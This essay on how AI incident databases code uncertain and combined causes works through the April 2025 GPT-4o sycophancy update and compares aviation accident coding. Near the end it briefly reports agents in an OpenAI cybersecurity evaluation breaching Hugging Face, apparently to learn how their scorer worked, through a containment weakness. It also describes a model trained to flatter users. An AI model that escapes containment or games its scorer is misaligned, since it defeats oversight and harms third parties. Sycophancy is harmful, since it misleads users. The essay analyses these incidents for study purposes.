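AIID also has a separate set of fields for each of CSET's two annotators. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page lists the same questions as the page for Annotator 1. Keeping their answers separate is useful when the annotators disagree. If one answers "yes" to the causal question and the other "no", the merged answer might be "maybe", the same as for an incident where both were unsure.

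### Recording that it was one of two causes

An annotator who can't identify the cause may still be able to narrow it down. Hoffmann narrowed 48 of the 200 incidents in her sample to two possibilities: either a developer had built the system to do harm, or a user had misused an existing one. She couldn't tell which because outsiders usually can't see what model a harmful tool uses. Someone who makes fake nude images, for example, may be using an app built for that purpose or a general image generator. Hoffmann's chart shows these cases separately from the confirmed ones.

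This is much more informative than 48 entries of "unknown". A count of incidents with either mechanism can include all 48. The total for each mechanism alone remains uncertain by up to 48 incidents, or 24% of the sample. This uncertainty matters because harm by design calls for measures against developers, while misuse calls for measures against users.

Hoffmann's default of treating borderline cases as unintentional is less informative. The published totals don't show how many incidents it affected, so a reader can't calculate how a different default would have changed the totals.

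Either-or entries would also suit technical causes. In the hospital case, the reports might show that a wrong number came from either the model or the surrounding software, but not which. Ticking both would record two faults when there was only one, and entering "unknown" would omit what the reports did establish.

### When to remove "Unknown"

AIID's editors now avoid "Unknown" in the fields for developers, deployers and harmed parties. Atherton and McGregor tell them to replace it with a class that the evidence supports, such as "scammers" or "chatbot developers", or to omit the tag if even the role is uncertain. Removing old "Unknown" tags is a high priority in their database cleanup plan because the tags carry little information and distort the counts.

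This makes sense for names, because AIID's entity pages collect all the incidents linked to one entity, and an entity called "Unknown" would look like a single developer with many incidents. The drawback is that an empty developer field can mean either that an editor searched and found nothing or that nobody searched. Atherton and McGregor provide a template for an editor's note saying that nobody has publicly identified the model or developer, which is worth using to distinguish the two cases.

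The rule about omission should not extend to causes. Deleting the 22 "unknown/unclear" entries from CSETv0 would make it look as if annotators had never examined those incidents. Replacing "unknown" with a broader class does work well for causes, though. An annotator who knows that a fault arose in training, but not whether the data or the reward signal was responsible, could enter "training, exact cause not reported".

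Atherton and McGregor handle disputes differently. If later reporting undermines a central claim, such as that a video was AI-generated, editors should revise the record to reflect the uncertainty. They may have to reclassify or remove the incident if the evidence no longer supports any AI involvement.

### How unknown entries change a percentage

CSETv0's annotators gave the specification label to 45 incidents. The share this represents depends on what a researcher does with the unknowns.

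| Factor | Share of all 100 incidents | Share of the 78 with a known factor | Possible range across all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 45% | 58% | 45% to 67% |
| Robustness | 35% | 45% | 35% to 57% |
| Assurance | 16% | 21% | 16% to 38% |

All three columns are based on the assumptions that every incident has an entry, that "unknown/unclear" always appears alone, and that annotators found every factor in the other 78 incidents.

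Reporting 45% means counting every unknown incident as something other than a specification failure. Reporting 58% means assuming that the unknown incidents resemble the known ones, and that about 13 of the 22 are therefore specification failures. That assumption may be wrong, because a bad goal is sometimes visible from what a system did, whereas recognising a robustness failure often requires knowing how the system's training differed from its use. Robustness failures could therefore be more common among the unknown incidents than among the known ones.

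The range requires no assumption about the unknowns. Its lower end, 45%, is the share if none of the 22 were specification failures, and its upper end is the share if all of them were: (45 + 22) / 100 = 67%. The range is wide, but specification was still more common than assurance whatever the unknowns were, because its lower end is above assurance's upper end of 38%. Robustness could overtake specification, but only if the unknowns included at least 11 more robustness failures than specification failures.

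Blank entries can widen the range. If only 91 incidents have an entry and the nine blanks are also undetermined, the upper limit for specification rises to 76%. The limit stays at 67% if the blanks mean that none of the three failures applied.

Entries that should have been "not applicable" change the denominator. Suppose 10 of the 22 incidents involved no technical failure. The question then applies to 90 incidents, 12 of them undetermined, so the share for specification is between 45/90 and 57/90, or 50% to 63%.

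*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a newer catalogue, handles this better. It covers 487 public disclosures about AI agents, which are systems that act through tools and delegated authority. It uses an explicit missing value when a source doesn't establish a fact. A separate flag marks the 113 records in which the AI's causal role is debatable, and another value marks the 36 records outside the scope of the security taxonomy it applies.

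The AI agent itself acted in 380 of the records, and 124 of these (33%) involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues checked in two ways how much the debatable records affected this share. Leaving them out barely changed the share (100 of 315, or 32%), but reassigning them to whichever causal role would make it as low or as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%.

A researcher who simply left out the debatable records would have missed most of this uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues call the 27% and 42% "identification bounds" to distinguish them from the margin of error in a sample. More records would shrink a margin of error, but the gap between these bounds would stay about the same if the new records were debatable as often as the old ones.

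Kumar and colleagues also rate 457 records as high confidence and 30 as medium confidence, based on the quality of the source. A record may be rated medium when only a secondary report can be found. A record with an excellent source can still have a debatable causal role, which is a good reason to record confidence in the source and confidence in the causal role separately.

### Known and potential causes in GMF

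According to the AI Incident Database, annotators using GMF mark a technical failure as "known" if it almost certainly contributed to the system's failure and "potential" if it probably did. Paeth and colleagues note that later reviewers can upgrade or downgrade either mark. For example, if a vendor's postmortem confirmed that the dosing table was outdated, a reviewer could change "potential" to "known".

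Neither mark fits a cause that is possible but unlikely. An annotator who thinks there is a 30% chance that the check was off has to leave the label out, and the record will look the same as if the annotator had ruled out this cause or never considered it.

How a researcher counts the marks can change totals considerably. "Generalization Failure" has 68 known and 24 potential entries, so it applies to 68 incidents if only known causes count and to 92 if potential ones count too, provided that no incident has both. The researcher could also weight the entries. If known labels were right 95% of the time and potential ones 70% (both figures are invented), the expected number would be 68 × 0.95 + 24 × 0.7, or about 81. GMF doesn't attach numbers to its marks, so the researcher would have to choose the weights and should state them.

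This choice even affects the order of the causes. "Distributional Bias" has 39 known entries and ranks fourth, behind "Generalization Failure", "Unsafe Exposure or Access" (47) and "Lack of Transparency" (42). Adding its 25 potential entries brings it to 64 and moves it up to second place. "Unsafe Exposure or Access" and "Lack of Transparency" can reach at most 62 and 57, because neither is among the five most common potential failures, the fifth of which has 15 entries.

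In the GMF pilot, annotators marked 48.68% of labels as known and 51.32% as potential. Pittaras and McGregor take this nearly even split as a sign that the reports contain little technical information. However, the percentages cover goals and methods as well as failure causes, and Pittaras and McGregor describe goals as nearly always known.

The split for causes is therefore probably less even. The pilot's averages and percentages fit 304 labels, of which 156 were potential and about 49 were goals. If all the goals were known, 156 of the other 255 labels, or 61%, were potential. The published figures don't separate methods from failure causes, so the share for causes alone could be higher or lower.

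### Two uncertain causes

Separate confidence marks on two causes limit the probability that the causes combined, but don't determine it. For example, if an annotator gives the outdated table and the switched-off check a probability of 0.7 each, a reader can't calculate the probability that the two faults combined from those numbers alone.

Imagine 100 incidents with the same evidence, of which 70 have the outdated table and 70 have the switched-off check. At most, all 70 are the same incidents. At least 40 must have both faults, because only 30 incidents lack the outdated table, which leaves no room for the other 40 with a switched-off check. The probability of both faults is therefore between 0.4 and 0.7. In general, for causes with probabilities p and q,

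max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q).

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 gives a probability of 0.49 that both faults were present, but this is correct only if the faults are independent, and often they aren't. If the annotator's evidence for both is the same leaked email, the probability is close to 0.7, because both findings depend on whether that email is genuine. It is closer to 0.4 if the outdated table was mainly in an old version of the software and the option for hospitals to switch off the check was mainly in the new one.

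The range widens with more causes. With three causes at 0.7 each, the probability that all were present is between 0.1 and 0.7, and with four it is between 0 and 0.7. Four is close to the pilot's average of 3.78 failure causes per incident. If "known" means a probability of 0.95, the probability that four known causes were all present is at least 0.8. A researcher looking for causes that acted together should therefore start with the incidents in which every relevant label is known.

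GMF's marks are also awkward for causes that exclude each other. If a wrong dose came from either the model or the software, but not both, the two probabilities can't both be above one half. If the evidence is evenly balanced, neither fault "probably" contributed, so the annotator can't properly mark either as potential. Marking both would also wrongly suggest that they may well have occurred together. The annotator's best option is to explain the alternatives in the comments, though users who filter by label won't see those comments.

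Even if both faults were certainly present, they need not have interacted, since each may have harmed a different patient. The annotator therefore also needs to estimate how likely the faults were to have interacted if both were present. If that probability is 0.5, the probability of an interaction in the example is between 0.2 and 0.35 (half of 0.4 and half of 0.7). Without this estimate, it could be anything from 0 to 0.7.

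### Does disagreement mean that the failure is opaque?

In Pittaras and McGregor's view, annotators disagree strongly about an incident because the AI system and the causes of its failure are opaque, ambiguous and hard to diagnose. If they are right, a researcher could treat disagreement as a warning and ask developers for more information about the incidents on which annotators disagreed most.

Two experts who don't know whether a translation system lacked training data have to guess, and they may guess differently. But people can also disagree when they know all the facts, because the labels are unclear. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently because the available categories overlap and serve different purposes. That point is mainly about differences between taxonomies,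 but GMF's own labels overlap too, so one annotator might choose "Limited Dataset" and another "Generalization Failure" even though they agree about what happened.

A single confidence mark can hide this difference as well. The guidelines in *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025), a project to label medical complications in hospital letters, recommend "low confidence" when information is missing or a description is unusual. For example, a letter may say a woman broke her leg but not which bone, or a doctor may attribute hallucinations to delirium, which rarely causes them. More facts about the fracture would remove the doubt, but in the delirium case the annotator already knows what the doctor wrote.

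The best available evidence on the dispute comes from CSET's harm taxonomy. Paeth and colleagues report that repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it. Better definitions don't make an incident less opaque, so at least some of the disagreement must have come from the coding scheme. Paeth and colleagues attribute part of the remaining variation to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences, which is a third explanation. Pittaras and McGregor co-wrote that later paper. But it concerns harm and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement about technical causes comes from unclear labels.

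GMF's labels were probably less settled than CSET's, since annotators were still creating labels during the pilot. Pittaras and McGregor published no disagreement figures that could distinguish between the explanations.

To separate the possible causes of disagreement, researchers could write an invented incident that states every relevant fact, including what was in the training data and who switched off which check, and ask several annotators to code it. Because no relevant facts are missing, any disagreement must come from the labels or the annotators. If the annotators then agreed after receiving clearer definitions, the labels were the problem.

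A second test could use real incidents whose postmortems came out late. Annotators would label each incident from the news reports, then again after reading the postmortem. If they disagreed on 40 of 100 labels at first and on 35 afterwards (again, invented numbers), the missing facts would explain little of the disagreement. A drop from 40 to 5 would support Pittaras and McGregor. Disagreement on many labels for one incident would also suggest that the failure is opaque, while disagreement on the same label across many incidents would suggest that the label is badly defined.

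Agreement doesn't show that a failure is well understood, either. Two annotators may both infer "Limited Training Data" from how translation systems usually fail, as GMF's method encourages, and both be wrong. Pittaras and McGregor also planned to show new annotators the labels others had already assigned. That might improve the labels, but it would make disagreement less informative, because people tend to follow what they are shown. Kumar and colleagues chose not to report agreement statistics because their second reviewer could see the existing labels.

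CSET's practice of having two people code independently is better for this purpose. It would improve further if annotators gave reasons for their doubt, such as "the reports don't say what the training data contained" or "I can't tell these two labels apart". An editor could then request the missing facts in the first case and rewrite the label definitions in the second.

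## Coding a failure caused by combined training pressures

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of the cause. A coder therefore has much more information than for most incidents, including OpenAI's view that several training changes acted together.

### From release to rollback

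OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

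Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI gave its first explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Three days later, OpenAI published the longer postmortem, which expanded this one cause into several. Someone coding the incident would have entered one cause on 30 April but at least three on 3 May.

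### What OpenAI asserts and what it suspects

The longer account explains how OpenAI updates its models. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them. For a major update, OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model.

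The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It included a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's theory is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI is much surer of some parts of this account than of others.

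| Claim | How firmly OpenAI makes it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from user ratings | Stated as fact |
| Each change looked beneficial on its own | Stated as fact |
| Each change contributed to the sycophancy once combined | "May have", in an early assessment |
| Together the changes weakened the primary reward signal | "We believe" |
| User ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
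| Memory makes sycophancy worse | True in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |
| No pre-release evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy | Stated as fact |

OpenAI knows which changes went into the update but only suspects what each one did. News coverage can easily obscure this distinction. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* cites OpenAI as saying that several training adjustments "collided to cause the problem". An annotator working from that sentence would have no reason to mark the causes as uncertain.

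The separate tests in the second row of the table don't show that each change was harmless by itself. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so a change that made the model somewhat more flattering could still have looked beneficial when tested alone, especially if users enjoyed the flattery.

### How harmless changes could tip the balance

An invented example shows how OpenAI's theory could work. Suppose the primary reward signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one. OpenAI adds two new signals, A and B, which both score the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. Each new signal takes a quarter of the total weight away from the primary signal. The flattering answer's overall advantage is then:

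- With neither new signal: −0.3
- With A or B alone: 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.3 = −0.125
- With both: 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.05

Training still favours honesty when either new signal is added alone, but it favours flattery when both are added. Coding flattery as 1 and honesty as 0 gives an interaction contrast of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the same as for two necessary faults.

The two new signals interact only in their effect on which answer wins. Their effects on the scores are additive, because each signal adds 0.175 to flattery's advantage whether or not the other is present. An engineer who looked at the scores and a user who looked at the answers could therefore disagree about whether the causes interacted, and both would be right about what they had measured.

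In real training, a model does not switch from honesty to flattery at an exact point, and OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals. A bigger gap in its theory is that OpenAI does not explain how better memory and fresher data, which are not obviously reward signals, would have weakened one.

### One culprit or several

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for its investigation, and its account is closer to OpenAI's first explanation. After the rollback, OpenAI teams examined the update and found that "the culprit" was giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Four employees mentioned another contributing factor, an automated tool OpenAI used to assess whether people liked their conversations. The tool sometimes gave good marks to problematic behaviour, such as the chatbot expressing emotional closeness. Neither of OpenAI's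 posts mentions this tool.

The two accounts can both be true if user ratings were the largest of several causes. But they could also describe quite different failures, as these invented rates of sycophantic answers show.

| | Neither | User ratings only | Other changes only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One culprit | 10% | 28% | 12% | 30% | 0 points |
| A combination | 10% | 13% | 12% | 30% | 15 points |

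If the ratings signal alone caused the failure, OpenAI could fix it by removing that signal and keeping everything else, while removing the other changes would hardly help. If the combination of the signal and the other changes caused it, removing either would eliminate most of the problem. A single-choice field would describe the first case well and the second badly.

The rollback can't distinguish them, because it removed all the changes at once. It allows a comparison of "neither" with "both" but provides no data for the two columns in between. To fill those in, OpenAI would have to measure sycophancy in versions with only some of the changes. It may have had such versions, since it often tests adjustments separately, but neither of its posts reports such a comparison, and there seems to be no later published test of which change mattered. A full comparison of three changes would require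 2³ = 8 versions, and OpenAI's "among others" means the April update contained more than three.

The "neither" column is also not zero, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, according to The New York Times. OpenAI kept that version because an older one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The April changes can therefore explain why the model got worse in April, but not why ChatGPT was already sycophantic before then.

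Some evidence concerns the effect of the whole update on users. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard sees 25 April as a turning point in reports of delusions linked to chatbots, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*. Monthly views of his 2023 article on the subject rose from about 100 to over 1,300, and many affected users and relatives wrote to him. The timing suggests that the update may have contributed, but the update was also widely discussed, which may have led people to look for his article and recognise older problems. Even if delusions did rise, that would not show which training change was responsible.

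### The warning before release

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update before everyone else. However, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements over the testers' impressions. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

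The A/B test was a poor check on this failure because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. A flattering model could do well in both training and the test. Four employees told The New York Times that users of the new version were also more likely to come back daily, a measure that had become important to the product team. Optimization pressure towards pleasing users may therefore have affected the outcome twice, first in training and then in the decision to launch.

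The sources conflict on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI did not regard the channel as part of the testing. A coder should record the point as disputed, because the lesson depends on whether anyone had identified the problem. If the team had, OpenAI needed to give it more say; otherwise, OpenAI mainly needed a better test.

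The launch decision passes the but-for test as clearly as the training does. If OpenAI had listened to its testers, only the people in the A/B test would have used the new model. Like the switched-off check in the hospital example, the decision let a fault reach people who could otherwise have avoided it.

### What the databases actually hold

The AI Incident Database appears to have no separate record of the April update, although Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts over eighty new incident IDs in April and May 2025. The database does include faults in training. Its *GPT-4o* page lists incident 729, in which poor data cleaning let spam and pornographic phrases into the model's Chinese vocabulary. That incident has its own record with a single report, and its title includes the cause.

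The most similar record is incident 1106 in the AI Incident Database, *Chatbots Allegedly Reinforced Delusional Thinking in Several Reported Users*. It covers reports from March to June 2025 about several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The record is classified only under MIT's taxonomy, and a program assigned the labels. It labeled the entity "AI", the intent "unintentional" and the timing "post-deployment". The risk category is "overreliance and unsafe use", which draws attention to how people used the chatbots, and no label concerns training.

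AIID does contain an account of the training causes, because editors attached The New York Times' investigation to two other records. Incident 1253, *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions*, covers OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. Incident 1192 is about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents have sued OpenAI.

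An annotator who found the investigation there would be wrong to copy the April training causes into the record on Raine, because the record dates his death to 11 April, two weeks before the update. Incident 1569 also predates the update. According to AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o Allegedly Reinforced California Man Michael Lines's Delusions Before Suicide Attempt*, a complaint alleges that GPT-4o validated the man's belief that he was Jesus in March. Earlier versions may have had some of the same faults, but an annotator would need separate evidence for that.

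The OECD's AIM also appears to have no entry for the update itself. The closest in date, OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), is from 20 May and describes users who came to believe that the chatbot was divine or had awakened them as prophets. The entry's reasoning attributes their delusions to the system's outputs.

Later entries come closer to identifying a cause. In OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), the reasoning for one article gives the AI's "malfunction or design" as the cause, with hallucinations and sycophantic behaviour as examples. The word "or" leaves open whether the system malfunctioned or worked as its makers planned. The entry on the GPT-4o lawsuits lists the principles "Safety" and "Human wellbeing" and the industry "Consumer services", none of which narrows down the cause.

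Sycophancy is the cause of harm to users in these entries, but the outcome to be explained in OpenAI's postmortem. A database could therefore list "sycophancy" as a cause and still record nothing about the training. OECD's entry *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026) covers research on excessive agreement in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and describes the problem as systemic. If several companies' models behave this way, the April changes at OpenAI can be only part of the explanation.

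### Coding the update under five schemes

The codes below are the author's own exercise. They are not published classifications by AIID, CSET, MIT or the OECD.

This entry codes the harm as the distress that the updated model's answers caused between its release and the end of the rollback. OpenAI acknowledges that sycophantic interactions can cause distress, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so some of them were probably affected. The entry excludes delusions and suicides because no available evidence connects a particular case to this version.

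In CSETv0, the cause field gets one label, "Specification", because OpenAI's guidelines discourage sycophancy and the behaviour therefore did not match what the designers intended. "Robustness" does not fit, because the problem came from the training and not from unusual inputs. "Assurance" does not fit either, because OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within days. OpenAI's testing before release was weak, but the field has no value for that.

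The harm type is psychological and the severity is "unclear/unknown". Intent is harder to code. OpenAI did not want a sycophantic model, which suggests "Accident", but "Deliberate or expected" applies if the system acted roughly as at least one person responsible for it expected. If members of the tone team recognised the sycophancy before launch, they arguably expected it. "Accident" still seems the better choice because those who objected did not make the final decision, but the disputed warning could change the code.

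Under CSETv1, distress is an intangible harm, so the annotator answers the causal question for intangible harm. "Yes" is reasonable because the distress came from what the model wrote. The answer would be the same if user ratings had been the only cause. If the exercise had included users' delusions, the evidence would support "maybe" at most.

In GMF, the goal is "Chatbot". The annotator may have to create labels for the failure causes, such as "Overweighted User Feedback", "Weakened Primary Reward" and "Flawed Conversation Scoring". The first can be marked "known" because both of OpenAI's posts and The New York Times' investigation point to it, though all three sources rely on people at OpenAI. The other two are "potential". Memory and fresher data get no label because "may have played a part" is weaker than the "probably" that GMF requires.

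Two of these three labels may describe the same thing. If user ratings received too much of the total weight, the primary signal necessarily received too little. The annotator should therefore explain the overlap in the comments:

OpenAI believes that several changes, including user feedback, together weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It has not published tests of each change separately.

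In MIT's causal taxonomy, the entity is "human", because OpenAI describes its own training choices as the main cause, and the intent is "unintentional". The timing is "post-deployment" if it refers to when users met the behaviour, or "pre-deployment" if it refers to when the training choices were made. The labels "human", "unintentional" and "post-deployment" together could suggest that someone made a mistake while operating ChatGPT. The program that coded incident 1106 would probably label the entity "AI" instead. All of these labels are defensible, but none shows that there was more than one training change.

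In the OECD's reporting framework, the annotator records the system's relation to the incident as both "direct cause", because its answers did the harm, and "human error", because its developers misjudged the training and the launch. The annotator ticks the boxes for training data and for the AI model, and describes the user ratings and the weakened reward signal in the short texts. The box for interaction between AI systems stays empty unless the conversation analysis tool was an AI system that influenced GPT-4o's training. "Actions taken" would mention the new system prompt and the rollback. Steps to reproduce the failure would be of little use to outsiders without access to the withdrawn model.

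The table shows what someone could later recover from each of these codings.

| | CSETv0 | CSETv1 | GMF | MIT | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded result | Specification | Yes, linked to harm | One known and two potential causes | Human, unintentional, post-deployment | Direct cause, human error, training data, AI model |
| Number of pressures | Lost | Lost | Distorted by overlap and omissions | Lost | Short text only |
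| Relative weight | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Short text only |
| Joint effect | Description only | Notes only | Comments only | Lost | Short text only |
| Missed warning | Description only | Notes only | Comments only | Lost | Free text only |
| Evidence for each pressure | Lost | Notes only | Passages and confidence marks | Lost | Supporting material, not tied to each pressure |

OpenAI has not published the relative weight of the pressures, so even a database with a field for it would have to record "not reported". OpenAI has described what it believes their joint effect was, but all five schemes either lose that description or leave it in text that users can't filter by cause.

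GMF preserves the most evidence, and the OECD framework has the most suitable places for an explanation. CSETv0's single label is accurate but would also fit a model with one badly chosen reward signal. An engineer searching by coded cause for failures in which several acceptable changes combined badly would not find this one under any of the five.

### Faults that can be fixed one at a time

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but in *2nd May 2025* he compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. That difference matters for coding, as an actual infrastructure postmortem shows.

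In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another, a server misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, and interfered with how the model chose its next word.

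The three bugs overlapped in time, and their different symptoms made user reports confusing. But each bug was in a separate part of the infrastructure, and engineers could find and fix it without working out what the other two had done. Three labels would describe this incident fairly well, with a note on which models each bug affected. The GPT-4o incident had no equivalent broken part. User ratings are often a useful signal, and whether they do harm depends on what else is in the training and how much each signal counts.

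Even Anthropic's bugs had interacting causes. A routine change in how the company distributed requests made the first bug affect many more requests, and new code exposed the third bug, which had been hidden in the compiler. A coder who recorded each bug as a single cause would miss these connections. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, Anthropic could trace each connection to a specific software change.

Outside investigators can add evidence that a developer's postmortem lacks. In July 2026 an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation led to a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which the AI Incident Database (AIID) lists on its *OpenAI* page as incident 1604. OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, each published a technical report in August. METR (August 2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*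 that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. AIID's summary, based on OpenAI's account, mentions a containment weakness in the evaluation. The incentive to understand the scorer and the containment weakness may both have been necessary, and a coder can record who supplied the evidence for each. By contrast, all the published explanations for GPT-4o's training depend on OpenAI or its staff.

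## Recording how the causes relate to each other

An engineer who wants to find failures like the GPT-4o update needs records of both the causes and how they are connected. Aviation is the obvious place to look for such a format, because McGregor modelled AIID partly on aviation's accident databases, whose coders have recorded several causes per event for decades.

### A primary problem and its contributing factors

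NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others about things that went wrong or nearly did. The last page of the *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) has one list of causes for contributing factors, such as weather, staffing, manuals, or software and automation, and another for the primary problem. The second list has mostly the same options, plus "Ambiguous".

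This design keeps the secondary causes that a single-choice field would lose and still gives each report a main problem for the statistics. It does not record how the causes are related. Suppose an aircraft descends too low because the chart was confusing and the crew was tired. The coder can tick "Chart or Publication" and "Human Factors" as contributing factors. If both were necessary, the coder could reasonably choose "Ambiguous" as the primary problem, but could also choose it for a report too vague to code.

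The ASRS form does record a relation between the parties to a communication breakdown. The coder picks one party from a list headed "Between" and another from a list headed "And", for example flight crew and maintenance. A similar pair of lists could link two contributing factors, but ASRS doesn't have one.

### What accident investigators code

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, records more about how causes relate to each other. In the coding system it used until 2008, investigators listed the events of an accident in order and put each finding under the event it helped explain. They could also mark a finding as a cause or a factor. The NTSB's *Annual Review of Aircraft Accident Data* for 2004 includes the codes for an accident in which a pilot took off against a weather briefer's advice, flew into fog and hit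 the ground.

| Event | Finding | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encounter with weather | Preflight briefing not followed | Factor |
| 1. Encounter with weather | Inadequate planning or decision | Cause |
| 1. Encounter with weather | Visual flight into conditions that require instruments | Cause |
| 1. Encounter with weather | Fog, drizzle or mist, and obscuration | Factor |
| 2. Collision with terrain | Clearance from the ground not maintained | Cause |
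| 2. Collision with terrain | Ground | (none) |

None of the AI schemes codes the order of events or links each cause to a specific event. Doing both would help with the hospital example. If one patient had an overdose and another had a file exposed, the database would list the two faults under different events, so readers could see that they were not joint causes.

The codes still leave out a relation that the investigators knew about. The investigators wrote in their conclusion that the pilot's poor planning "resulted in" the flight into fog, but the codes only list the two causes next to each other. The codes also don't show that the fog and the decision to fly were dangerous only together. They mark one as a factor and the other as a cause, although the pilot would probably have been safe if either had been absent.

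The difference between a cause and a factor is largely a convention. The NTSB describes factors as circumstances that contributed to the cause, and gives the example of an aircraft damaged on rough terrain after its engine failed. The engine failure is the cause and the terrain is a factor, even if smooth ground would have prevented the damage. In 2004, only 47 of the 719 citations of environmental conditions listed them as causes. The convention later changed. Majumdar, Marais and Rao (2021) found in *Analysis of General Aviation Fixed-Wing Aircraft Accidents Involving Inflight Loss of Control* that the NTSB has tended to mark weather and objects as causes under the newer coding system. A researcher comparing the two periods might mistake this change in coding for weather becoming more dangerous.

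The 2004 totals do give a minimum for how often two kinds of cause appear together. Of 1,585 accident reports with data, 1,444 cited people and 719 cited the environment, so at least 1,444 + 719 − 1,585 = 578 reports, or 36%, cited both. As with the AI databases, the overlap doesn't show how often the two interacted.

Since 2008, some findings have partly recorded a relation, because each can carry a modifier. After an instructor continued into a known area of thunderstorms and the aircraft broke up, NTSB (2025) coded the storm as "Decision related to condition". In an icing accident, NTSB investigators gave the ice the modifier "Effect on equipment". These modifiers link a cause to a decision or to equipment without identifying which one. The thunderstorm report lists only one decision, so a reader can guess which was meant, but could not do so if investigators had criticised both a pilot's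 decision and a dispatcher's. Other modifiers are even vaguer. When a large bird struck an aircraft and the instructor could not recover from the descent that followed, NTSB investigators coded the bird as "Contributed to outcome".

The newer format may also have lost some information about how causes relate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, publishes a copy of the NTSB's data. According to FAA's *Data Dictionary*, the table of findings in that copy has a column for cause or factor, but none for the event that a finding explains or for links between findings. FAA's *Business Rules* states that the codes do not rank causes by importance.

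In May 2026 the NTSB (2026) added investigators' findings to its public accident dashboard, so anyone can now filter accidents by them. This makes it much easier to find accidents with two particular findings, but users still have to read the report to learn whether one finding led to the other.

### Linking the codes afterwards

Majumdar and her co-authors propose a way to recover some of the missing links. They translate the NTSB's codes into states, which last for some time, and triggers, which move the aircraft or pilot from one state to another. For example, an impaired pilot is a state and an engine failure is a trigger. They then use a set of rules to put the states in order and attach triggers to them.

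They demonstrate this on an accident in Maine in 2012. During take-off, a small Cessna hit a vehicle crossing the runway, which broke part of the plane's tail. The pilot kept going, and the plane stalled and spun into the ground. The NTSB's codes included a runway incursion, a collision, a loss of control, an impact with terrain, and failures by the pilot and airport staff. The model turns these codes into a chain, but three states in the chain had no coded trigger, and the rules could fill only some of these gaps.

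Majumdar and colleagues applied the method to 5,726 accidents involving loss of control in flight. In 94.87% of them, no code described how the loss of control led to the accident. The existing cause codes were also often circular. From 2009 to 2017, the most common cause of losing control, cited in 59% of the accidents, was the pilot's "aircraft control". GMF has a similar problem when "Generalization Failure" appears as the cause of a system's poor performance on new cases.

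The method handles "A produced B" well because it stores chains. It is less useful when two causes were both necessary. For example, if a pilot is ill while an engine is failing, the model can show both conditions at once, but not whether the pilot would have coped with either alone.

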